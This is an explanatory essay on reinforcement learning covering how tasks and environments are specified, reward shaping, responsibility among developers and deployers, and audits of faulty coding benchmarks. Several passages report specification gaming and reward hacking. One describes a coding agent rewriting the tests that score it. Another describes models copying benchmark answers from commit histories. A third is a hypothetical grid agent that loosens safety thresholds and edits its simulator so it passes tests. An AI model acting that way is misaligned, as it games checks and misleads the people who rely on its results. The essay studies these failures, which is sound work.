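# Specifying a Task and Shaping an Environment: How Each Affects a Learned Agent, and Who Is Responsible for the Outcome

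## How an agent learns from rewards in an environment

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a setting, called the environment, and receives rewards, which are numbers that score its behaviour. Training adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The people who build the agent specify its task by deciding what counts as success, and they shape its environment by deciding what it can observe, reach and change. Both kinds of choice affect what the agent does, and both can contribute to harm it causes. Different people often make these choices, sometimes in different companies, which makes it less obvious who should be held responsible for the result.

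### The loop

The agent receives an observation of its environment and chooses an action. The environment changes, partly because of that action. The agent then receives a reward and a new observation, and chooses again.

In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. Even a robot's motors and joints therefore belong to the environment, and the agent is only the part that chooses actions. The reward calculation also belongs to the environment, because an agent that could rewrite its own reward would have no task to learn.

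A *state* describes the situation completely enough that knowing earlier events wouldn't help predict what comes next. An *action* is a choice open to the agent in that state. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. The *reward function* gives the number the agent receives for taking a given action in a given state.

The can-collecting robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows why the transition function matters as much as the reward. The robot's state is its battery charge, either high or low, and it receives a reward of 1 for each can. If it searches for cans when the charge is low, the battery may run out, and then someone has to rescue the robot and it receives −3. Waiting for people to bring cans is safe but earns less. Whether the robot should search therefore depends on the states that searching is likely to lead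 to, as well as on the next reward.

So training aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over a whole attempt, or *episode*. Researchers commonly shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, Murphy (2024) shows how the discount factor γ affects the value of later rewards. When γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker route is worth slightly more. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. Setting γ to 1 counts every reward in full, which is safe when the episode has a known end.

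Together these pieces make a Markov decision process, or MDP. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, writes it as one tuple:

M = (S, A, T, γ, P₀, R)

Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions, T the transition function, P₀ the probability of starting in each state, and R the reward function. The *policy*, written π, is missing from the list because it belongs to the agent: it is the rule that gives, for each state, the probability of choosing each action. (The tuple also sets R beside T with no line between them, and authors disagree about whether the reward is part of the environment.)

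Often the agent observes only part of the state. For example, a robot in a maze may see a door but be unable to tell which of many similar doors it is. Adding a set of observations to the formal model makes it a *partially observable* MDP. A good policy in this setting has to use some record of past observations and actions.

### A box, a goal and a rug

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) simulates a household robot on a 15-by-15 grid. The robot has to push a box across a room to a goal as quickly as it can, and a rug lies in the way. Each action reduces the robot's reward by 1. Pushing the box over the rug dirties the rug. The paper assigns this harm a value of 5, but the robot's reward doesn't include it.

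In a simplified version, the robot always moves as intended, whereas in the simulation it slips to the right one time in ten. We assume that the route over the rug takes 6 steps, the route around it takes 8, and γ is 1.

| Route | Steps | Robot's return | Cost of the dirt | Owner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the rug | 6 | −6 | −5 | −11 |
| Round the rug | 8 | −8 | 0 | −8 |

The best policy under the stated reward is to cross the rug, which scores −6, compared with −8 for the detour. The owner is affected by both the steps and the dirt, so crossing the rug gives the owner −11, compared with −8 for the detour.

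In the tuple for this robot, each state in S records the robot's position in the room and whether it is pushing the box. A is the set of moves, T moves the robot one square in the chosen direction, P₀ puts it at its starting place, and R is −1 for every step until the box reaches the goal. This description leaves out the rug. The reward has no penalty for dirtying it, and the state doesn't distinguish a square of rug from a square of bare floor. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein set up their robot's state in the same way. The owner might have a penalty for the dirt added to the reward, which would change the task specification, or might roll up the rug, which would change the environment.

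### From scores to a policy

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's robot computes the best policy from a model of its moves and their costs, rather than learning it. A learning robot starts without such a model and learns by trial and error. If the learning goes well, it arrives at the same route, because it maximises the same return.

One of the oldest learning methods, REINFORCE, is simple enough to follow by hand. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey, describe it as raising the probability of actions that lead to high total reward and lowering the probability of those that lead to low reward. "High" and "low" are relative to a baseline, often an estimate of the return to expect. The update is the average, over many attempts, of

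(G − b) × ∇ log π(a)

where G is the return, b is the baseline, and the last term is the direction in which to change the policy's internal numbers so as to make the chosen action a more likely.

Suppose the robot's only real decision comes at the edge of the rug, and at first it crosses half the time. Its average return is then −7. Crossing the rug scores −6, one better than average, so an update after a crossing makes crossing more likely. Going round scores −8, one worse than average, so an update after going round makes that less likely, which also makes crossing more likely. If a single number θ sets the probability of crossing, as 1/(1 + e^−θ), and each update moves θ by the full average above, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.62, then 0.73, then 0.80, and keeps rising slowly towards 1.

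Dirt is not part of this calculation, so the robot never weighs the rug against the two steps and decides that the rug matters less. More training does not help, because each update makes the robot more likely to cross. The robot has learned badly only by a standard that the training never applied.

If every attempt gets the same return, G − b is zero and the policy doesn't change. This is a practical problem in tasks that give a reward only on success. As Devidze points out, an agent that has not yet received a reward keeps acting at random, and when a reward comes at the end of a long sequence of actions, it is hard to tell which actions led to it.

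### Language models as agents

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. It can also be an agent that learns from rewards in an environment, even though it has no body. Most of the agents that people now argue about are large language models.

Before any reinforcement learning, developers train the agent's network to reproduce huge amounts of human text, and often then on examples of good answers, so its behaviour is not random at the start. The simplest reinforcement learning that follows is an MDP with a single step. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the state is the prompt, the action is the whole reply, and the episode ends after one score. An agent that uses tools has a longer episode. Its actions are either ordinary text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, or tool calls, which fetch information or change something. The agent then receives an observation,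 which is usually more text and usually shows only part of the environment's state. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which the agent goes south and receives a line placing it in front of a garden, while the full map stays hidden.

Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, collected accounts from 18 people who build or buy such training material. They use "environment" to mean the actions the model can take and the context that determines what those actions do. A task is a prompt together with a *grader*, the program or model that scores the attempt. In one of their examples, the prompt asks the model to fix a bug in a software repository. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands, and the operating system responds as it would to any user. The grader then runs the repository's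 tests to check whether they pass. The developer's training program uses many such scored attempts to adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour.

Several popular methods score each attempt against other attempts at the same task. If all the attempts pass, or all fail, each relative score is zero, as in the rug example, and there is nothing to learn from. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time. So what a model learns depends on which tasks its trainers pick, as well as on how they score them.

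A model trained on a single repository would learn little beyond it, so developers train across many environments. Programs generate some of these. *RLVE* (2025) describes an environment in which the model must sort a list of numbers. A generator makes up the list, a template turns it into a prompt, a program checks the answer, and raising the difficulty setting makes the list longer. A single environment can also support many tasks, and Barber and Denain say that an imitation of Excel might support hundreds.

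When an agent is trained on many tasks, the prompt has to specify part of what the fixed reward specified for the robot. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) defines a reward function that takes the written instruction and the state as inputs, so the same spreadsheet can be a success under one instruction and a failure under another. This training produces a policy that responds to instructions in general. When a user later types a request that no grader has scored, the model acts on it with whatever habits it learned from the scored requests. The user has set a task in words, without writing a reward function and usually without knowing which ones were used in training.

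### Training, testing and use

In a training environment, scores change the policy. In a testing environment, people use the scores to judge whether the agent is good enough, without changing the policy. The environment of use is where the agent does its work, and often nobody scores it there.

The same software can be used for both training and testing. Barber and Denain report that developers use environments for both purposes, though an employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as those for testing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls each attempt at a test task a *trial* and the full record of that attempt a *transcript*. It runs several trials per task because a model's output varies from one to the next. The company also mentions a model that failed a test as written while finding a better solution for the user.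 A test score, like a reward, reflects the grader's standard, which may differ from what anybody wanted.

Training can also continue while an agent is in use. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from Berkeley, distinguishes between methods that learn from stored data and methods that update the policy while it is running. When a video recommender updates its policy while running, its viewers are the training environment.

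The separation matters a lot for the robot. Suppose its makers train and test it only in bare rooms. It learns to take the shortest path, which is harmless on a bare floor, and it passes every test. Then someone switches it on in a sitting room with a rug, which changes the environment but not the policy or the reward that trained it.

### The people involved

Five roles recur, and two of them can change hands between training and use.

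| Role | What the person or organisation does | With the robot | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-setter | Decides what the agent is to achieve, by reward, grader or instruction | The engineer who charges 1 per step; later, whoever tells the robot where to put the box | The author of the prompts and tests; later, whoever types a request |
| Environment-builder | Decides what the agent can observe, reach and do | The maker of the practice rooms; later, whoever arranges the furniture | The supplier of the practice repositories; later, whoever grants access to real ones |
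| Developer | Trains the agent | The robot company | The AI company |
| Deployer | Puts the finished system to use | A firm that installs robots in rented flats | A firm that gives the agent to its programmers |
| User | Works with the system or asks things of it | The resident | The programmer |

In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's set-up, the person who rearranges the room is typically the user. They distinguish the user, who may know nothing about the reward function, from the robot's designer, who wrote that function but may never have seen the room.

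Software makes it easy for one company to build an environment and another to train an agent in it. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*, a framework for building environments, packages each one as a self-contained unit that a training program can run remotely with a few standard commands, such as "step" and "reset". Barber and Denain found specialised start-ups selling environments to AI companies, alongside older data firms such as Surge and Mercor. Product companies are also natural partners, since they know their own software best. The same supplier often provides both the environment and the tasks.

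Other companies keep the work in-house, to save the supplier's margin or to keep their training priorities secret. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can use its own users' data to build training tasks. Such a company may set the training tasks, build the environments, train the model and deploy it, while its customers only set their own tasks for the deployed model.

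## Where the task ends and the environment begins

In the box-pushing robot example, a change of task is easy to tell from a change of environment because the reward function and the rug are separate. The distinction is harder to draw for a time limit, a written instruction or a set of automatic tests, and researchers disagree about what "task" and "environment" cover.

### A task without a reward

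Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice has something in mind that she wants Bob to do. She then needs a signal that will get him to do it, and a reward function is one such signal. On this view a reward expresses a task, more or less well, and the task exists before anyone writes the reward. They propose three forms that it might take:

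- A *set of acceptable policies*. Every policy in the set is good enough and every other policy is not. For the box-pushing robot, the set might contain every policy that delivers the box and stays off the rug.
- An *ordering of policies*. Alice might rank going round the rug above crossing it, and crossing it above never delivering the box. The ordering can be partial, which means that she may leave some pairs unranked.
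- An *ordering of trajectories*. A trajectory is a step-by-step record of what happened in one attempt. Alice might rank highly any record in which Bob reaches the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least gets to a halfway point in under twenty.

Naming a goal, or the single best policy, would be simpler, but it leaves out how the worse policies compare with each other. Abel and colleagues describe a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. If the task is "reach the goal as quickly as possible", an agent that walks into the fire and an agent that never leaves its starting square both fail. The task doesn't rank one failure above the other, though Alice would probably prefer the agent that stays put.

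None of these forms contains a number, and other researchers have also specified tasks without one. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) defines a task as a logical formula that is true or false of a whole attempt, and makes a reward function optional. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, such as "stay out of bad states until you reach the goal". Each of these proposals provides a standard for telling success from failure, which is what "task" means from here on.

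### What remains without the reward

Abel and colleagues define the environment as everything in a Markov decision process except the reward function: the states, the actions, the transition function, the starting state and the discount factor.

The discount factor is the odd item on that list. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, keeps only the states, actions and transitions in the environment and moves the discount into the task, with the reward. In White's simulation, a taxi loses reward for each step and a little more for each turn, and the penalty for turning doubles with a passenger aboard. When the discount at pick-up is 0.1, the best policy is to approach the passenger from a direction that saves turns later, and the whole trip scores −7.7. When that discount is 0, nothing after the pick-up affects the approach, so the taxi approaches with the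 fewest turns, has to turn more afterwards, and scores −8. The two runs differ only in the weight on the second half of the trip. How much a later result matters is a question about success, so White's placement is better, at least where somebody chooses the discount to express a preference.

Other authors use one of the two words to cover nearly everything. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in the DeepMind post *Specification gaming*, count the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as part of the "task specification". In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They call this a misspecified task because the designer had made false assumptions about the simulator's physics. Gilbert and colleagues go further and treat the words as synonyms. Their glossary has an entry for "Environment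 (a.k.a. specification)" that covers actions, rewards, observations and states.

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, use "environment shaping" for every design choice that engineers make by hand to get a robot to learn, including the reward, and they acknowledge that this widens an older term. In their experiments, a simulated robot hand scored 38,777 after training with all the hand-made choices in place. It scored 0 when they removed the intermediate rewards, 0 when every attempt began from the same position, and 2,114 when they removed the prepared observations. One choice was harmful, since training with a single goal instead raised the score to 141,155. Choices other than the reward could matter as much as the reward did, so an engineer who needs the hand to work has no particular reason to treat the reward separately.

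Each of these usages suits its purpose, but none suits questions of responsibility well. If "task" includes the simulator, "the task was badly specified" could refer to a mistake by the person who wrote the reward or by the person who wrote the physics, and those people may work for different companies. Park and colleagues themselves rely on the narrower distinction. They judge each trained policy in a separate, unshaped test environment, against a task specification that the shaping doesn't change. Without a fixed standard like this, they could not tell whether their shaping had helped.

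So "environment" here means everything the agent acts in, and "environment shaping" means changing that while leaving the standard of success alone.

### Telling which one has changed

To tell whether a change to a system affects the task or the environment, we can check whether it alters the verdict on a full record of an attempt, including things the agent could not observe. If an attempt that used to count as a success would now count as a failure, the task has changed. If the verdict on every possible record stays the same, but some attempts have become impossible, or more or less likely, the environment has changed.

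This test uses Abel and colleagues' ordering of trajectories because that form carries over best when the environment changes. Policies choose among particular actions, so removing one action forces Alice to rewrite her list of acceptable policies even though what she wants hasn't changed. Her verdict on a trajectory in which a box is delivered across a dirty rug can stay the same in any room. But a reckless policy sometimes gets lucky and produces a good trajectory, so when the task is about avoiding risk, the test has to compare policies.

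Whether a change alters the task also depends on whose judgment we use. The robot's owner objected to the dirt all along, so adding a penalty for it changes the *stated* task and brings it closer to the *intended* one. Below, a change of task means a change to the stated task.

A designer who wants the robot off the rug can penalise crossing it or put up a barrier. With a penalty of 5, crossing scores −11 and going round scores −8, so the robot goes round. A barrier produces the same behaviour, but it prevents the crossing without changing its score. If a sofa then blocks the usual detour and the next one takes 14 steps, the penalised robot crosses the rug, since −11 is better than −14, while the robot behind the barrier walks the 14 steps. A penalty of 1 would not have kept the robot off the rug even with the usual detour open, because crossing would have scored −7, which is better than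 −8.

A time limit is part of the task if a delivery after step thirty is worthless to the customer, but part of the training environment if the trainer merely stops each practice run at step thirty and starts another. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that the learning method has to handle these cases differently. When the limit belongs to the task, the agent needs to observe how much time is left, because the best action in the same room depends on whether two steps remain or two hundred. When the limit only divides training into runs, the method should still count the rewards the agent could have expected after the cutoff. Both corrections improved learning significantly.

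Benchmarks often treat the time limit as a fixed part of the problem. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines tasks in which the agent should reach a target as fast as possible, so the time limit used in training can change without changing the task. The limit still substantially affected how well agents learned, and it can determine whether an agent learns the task at all. A longer limit gives an untrained agent more time to stumble on the target, but it can also leave the agent stuck for longer in an unhelpful state.

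A system prompt is text that a developer or deployer places before the user's input. Formally, all of it is environment, because the agent observes it, but some of its sentences can also define the task. For example, a shop might add the line "never refund more than £50" to its customer-service agent's prompt. A £60 refund that would have counted as a success before now counts as a failure, so that line is part of the task. A line that gives today's date or describes the order database changes what the agent knows, but not whether a refund counts as a success. Removing the refund tool changes what the agent can do. Anyone separating task from environment therefore has to classify the prompt sentence by sentence, and different people may have written those sentences.

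As Abel and colleagues note, a reward can define the task or help the agent find a solution. A small bonus for each step towards the goal changes the score on almost every record, even though the designer's idea of success stays the same. If the bonus doesn't change which policies are best, it is a learning aid and belongs with the training method. Otherwise, the designer has changed the stated task, intentionally or not. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which a bonus for hitting green blocks made circling the same blocks the best policy.

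### When the agent can reach the grader

A grader applies the task's standard, but it can also be part of the environment. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, every task specification exists physically somewhere, as a program on a computer or as preferences in somebody's head, and an agent acting in the real world may be able to affect it. If a coding agent can edit the tests that score it, those test files are part of its environment like any other file. The standard the tests were supposed to apply still defines the task, so an attempt that passes because the agent rewrote the tests is a failure. Making the files read-only changes the environment but not the task.

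A grader that nobody tampers with can also depart from the task. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that AI companies have widely used to measure coding ability. The model receives a description of a fault and must repair it, and hidden tests decide whether the repair passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. They found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4 per cent of them:

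| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working fix fails unless the model happens to choose that name. In another, the original programmers fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

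OpenAI picked the 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs, so they are not a random sample. Unfair tests are likely to be common among problems that a good model keeps failing. If none of the other 362 problems had any faults, the rate for the whole set would be about 16 per cent. The selection also makes it harder to find the opposite fault, tests so loose that a wrong repair passes, because models would mostly pass problems with such tests.

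OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and only those received a close review. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision; 200 tasks were judged broken (27.4 per cent of the public set). In the other, five engineers per task, working separately, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). Both counts omit any faults that the filter missed.

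In the one outside check, the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's estimates are higher, but they also count tasks whose tests are too loose. The agent-assisted review put those at 4.1 per cent of the benchmark and the engineers put them at 9.4 per cent. Without them, OpenAI's two estimates fall to roughly 23 and 25 per cent, close to the top of the post's range.

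Models sometimes pass broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3 per cent of the public tasks, so even on the lower count, the tasks they pass must include some that the reviewers judged broken, equal to nearly 8 per cent of the benchmark. Loose tests account for some of these passes, and memory may account for more. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a parameter from the software's published release notes that the tests required but the description did not. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied the answers from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

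These faults have different sources. A test that requires an unmentioned function name is a fault in the task, because it applies the wrong standard. An answer left in the commit history is a fault in the environment, and whoever built the environment could remove the history without changing any tests. The remembered release notes come from the model's training data, which neither the test author nor the environment builder chose.

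### A task that no reward can express

Careful people could have avoided most of those faults, but Abel and colleagues give an example, with only two states and two actions, of a failure that no amount of care would fix.

Picture a cleaning robot that goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall. In each room it either mops or dusts, and then it moves to the other room. The owner wants one room mopped and the other dusted, and doesn't mind which is which. So two of the four possible policies are acceptable. The reward is *Markov*, meaning that it depends on the current room and the current job and on nothing earlier. Write K for a reward in the kitchen and H for one in the hall, with a small letter for mopping or dusting. Starting in the kitchen, one round earns:

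| Kitchen | Hall | Acceptable? | Return for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mop | Dust | Yes | Kₘ + γH_d |
| Dust | Mop | Yes | K_d + γHₘ |
| Mop | Mop | No | Kₘ + γHₘ |
| Dust | Dust | No | K_d + γH_d |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to Kₘ + K_d + γHₘ + γH_d, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If the two acceptable policies are equally good and optimal, the other two can't score higher, and since the sums match, they can't score lower either. All four tie, so the rewards don't discourage the robot from mopping everything. Even if the acceptable policies only have to beat the unacceptable ones, and need not tie with each other, their returns would have to add up to more than the unacceptable returns do.

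Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount or where the actions lead makes no difference. Letting the state include the robot's previous job does work, because a reward of 1 for switching jobs then gives the owner what she wants. An inexpressible task can therefore be a sign that the state leaves something out, as Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*. But the environment-builder usually decides what the state records, so a task-setter who controls only the reward cannot fix the omission.

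How often this happens is less clear. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, using tiny artificial environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that, for any finite environment, either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

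The result covers only rewards that depend on one step at a time. A grader that inspects the finished round can check for one mopped room and one dusted room. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) defines the reward on the whole trajectory in this way, and notes that it usually cannot be split into separate rewards for each step. Tests that run after a coding agent finishes its task work the same way, so the limit matters less for such agents than for a robot that receives a reward at every step. Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable in general to learn from history-based rewards, because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length.

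### The same reward in another environment

A reward that expresses a task correctly may stop doing so when the environment changes. Littman and colleagues give a simple example in which an agent must reach a goal without entering a bad state. One route always passes through a bad state for one step before reaching the goal. On the other, the agent has probability 1 − p of reaching the goal without entering a bad state, and probability p of entering a bad state and staying there forever. The second route is the right choice whenever p is below 1, because the first never succeeds.

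Now try to express this as a reward, with +1 for reaching the goal, −r for each step in a bad state, and a discount of 0.8. The certain route is worth 0.8 − r. Being stuck for ever costs r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …), which is 5r, so the gamble is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr. The gamble wins when

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p

If p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. If p is 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. Raising the penalty makes the problem worse, because the loss from the trap grows faster than the loss from the single bad step. The task is the same in both cases, but the reward fails in the second because the floor is more slippery.

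Abel and colleagues prove more generally that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward suits them all. Alice may therefore need to know exactly which environment Bob will be in before she can write his reward.

*What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, an essay on AI alignment, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what the agent can observe. Suppose the reward counts the blue pixels in a robot's camera image. If the robot can only move about, it will look for blue objects. If it can also put a solid blue picture in front of its lens, it can get more reward that way. Very different situations can produce the same image, so nobody can tell what the reward encourages without knowing what the robot can do. The essay concludes that alignment is "a property of a reward function in an environment".

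The essay's claim covers only rewards based on the current observation, or the last few. If the agent observes everything, and the environment is finite and deterministic, some reward exists whose only optimal policy is a desirable one. This is compatible with the mopping example, since an owner who settles for a mopped kitchen and a dusted hall can reward those two jobs, but she can't leave the choice open. One reader replied that the reward could depend on the agent's internal model of the world instead of its camera image. The author answered that the model would then have to distinguish what people care about very cleanly, and doubted that this was feasible.

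A stronger reply is that the trouble lies with rewards, not tasks. Littman and colleagues' formula, "avoid bad states until you reach the goal", is correct at any value of p. This reply seems right, and it is the main reason for keeping the task separate from the reward, but formulas have two drawbacks. First, some are impossible to learn from. If the task is to stay in a good state for ever, no finite number of trials can distinguish an action that is perfectly safe from one that fails once in a very long while. Littman and colleagues get round this by giving each requirement a small chance of expiring at every step, which makes the task learnable but changes it slightly. Second, the formula mentions bad states, and something has to mark them. The box-pushing robot's state leaves out the rug, so a formula about the rug would have nothing to refer to.

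The distinction between task and environment is therefore useful for sorting changes, and usually for identifying who made them. It is much less useful for sorting components, because a system prompt or a test file can belong to both. People working on either side still need to understand the other: the person who writes the reward has to know about physical conditions such as a slippery floor, and the person who builds the environment has to know what people care about, such as the rug.

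## What changes when the task is specified differently

The owner of the box-pushing robot could leave the room as it is and have a penalty p subtracted from the robot's reward for crossing the rug. Crossing then scores −6 − p, and going round still scores −8. The robot goes round once p is greater than 2, the number of steps that crossing saves. That threshold depends on the length of the detour, not on how much the owner minds the dirt. But the best penalty is 5, because the owner minds the dirt as much as 5 extra steps. With that penalty, the robot crosses only when going round would take more than 5 extra steps, whatever the layout of the room.

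The size of the penalty also affects how quickly the robot learns. In the earlier calculation, the robot initially crossed with probability 0.50. A penalty of 3 lowers that to 0.44, 0.38 and then 0.32 over three updates, while a penalty of 5 lowers it to 0.32 in one update.

All this assumes that the robot can perceive the rug, or something that reliably indicates its presence. If the rug never moves, the robot only needs to sense its own position, because it can learn which squares carry an extra penalty. But suppose it trains in many rooms with the same layout, and the rug lies on the short route in a fraction q of them. A robot that senses only its position has to take the same route in every room. With a rug penalty of 5, the total penalty for the short route averages 6 + 5q, so the robot takes the detour only if q is above 0.4. If 30 per cent of the rooms have a rug in the way, it drives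 over every rug. If 60 per cent do, it avoids every rug but also makes a pointless detour in all the other rooms. Changing the penalty can't fix this, because the robot has no sensor to detect which rooms have a rug in the way.

### Bonuses along the way

The penalty is meant to change which route is best, unlike the bonuses mentioned earlier, which are meant only to help the agent learn. Adding such bonuses is called *reward shaping*, and it's easy to get wrong.

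Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal four steps away and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99. To speed up learning, its trainer adds a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal but subtracts nothing for a step back. A robot that steps forward and back forever then receives a discounted total of 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … ≈ 50.25, compared with 13.64 for going straight to the goal.

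Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which bonuses are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. For this robot, Φ can be minus the distance to the goal. Then set the bonus for moving from s to s′ at

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A step forward from the start earns 1.03, and the step back costs 0.96.

| Plan | No bonus | +1 per step forward | Difference of potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 9.70 | 13.64 | 13.70 |
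| Back and forth for ever | 0 | 50.25 | 4.00 |

The last column is exactly 4 higher than the first in both rows. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over an attempt that passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential except the first and last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving −Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) after n steps. The second term vanishes if the attempt ends in a state with potential 0, or if it goes on forever with γ below 1 and bounded potentials. The bonuses then change the return by −Φ(s₀), here 4, whatever the agent does. Since every policy's return changes by the same amount, the ranking of the policies stays the same. If the environment is partly random, the sum is the same for each possible sequence of states, and therefore on average.

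Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any bonus that can't be written as such a difference, there is some environment and original reward for which the bonus changes the best policy. The rug penalty works only because it isn't a difference of potentials. If the robot lost 5 on stepping onto the rug and got 5 back on stepping off, crossing would score −6 again (with γ at 1) and the robot would cross as before.

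The theorem's guarantee may not hold if the trainer stops a run early and ignores everything after the cutoff. The leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) then does not vanish, and the robot gains by being close to the goal when time runs out. The theorem also concerns only which policy is best, and training may never find that policy. Park and colleagues' robot hand scored 0 without its intermediate rewards, so a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged can still determine whether the agent learns anything.

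### Specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues give the boat that circled for green blocks as an example of bad shaping and of a wider problem they call specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The final reward can also cause specification gaming. In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm wasn't touching the block. Instead of picking up the block and placing it, which is fairly hard, the arm flipped it upside down so that its bottom face was in the air.

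A fuller reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are obvious once someone has seen the flipped block. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, a poor learning algorithm might never have found the flip, so a reward that was good enough for one agent can fail with a better learner. Learning the reward from people's judgments doesn't solve the problem either. In another of their examples, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object hovered between the object and the camera, and the human evaluator mistook this for a grasp.

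Developers usually patch a loophole like this when they see it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that patching is no longer enough for large models because they can reason about how they are evaluated, which makes reward hacking more than a collection of local bugs. If so, it matters how much a designer would have to specify in advance to be safe without patches.

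### How much a safe objective would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to calculate this. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Its reward increases, but so does the risk of a disastrous blackout.

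In this model, the designer has true preferences over outcomes and writes a *proxy*, a stand-in reward, once, in advance, without knowing which environment the agent will face. The true reward and the proxy are both *consequentialist*, meaning they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. The agent then learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

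Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. One is the best result available to a policy with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the result of expertly maximising a goal unrelated to what the designer wants. They assume that this is much worse, because a very capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the two.

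Their main theorem puts a minimum on the information about the designer's preferences that a proxy must contain if it is to keep the agent at or above V:

bits ≥ (1/a) × D

Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome makes that chance highest. D measures the distance between V and a number b, which is slightly above the value that an arbitrary goal achieves:

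D = V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))

Roughly, the designer has to identify a safe outcome, which takes about D bits. But that outcome may be unreachable, so the designer also needs a list of about 1/a fallbacks.

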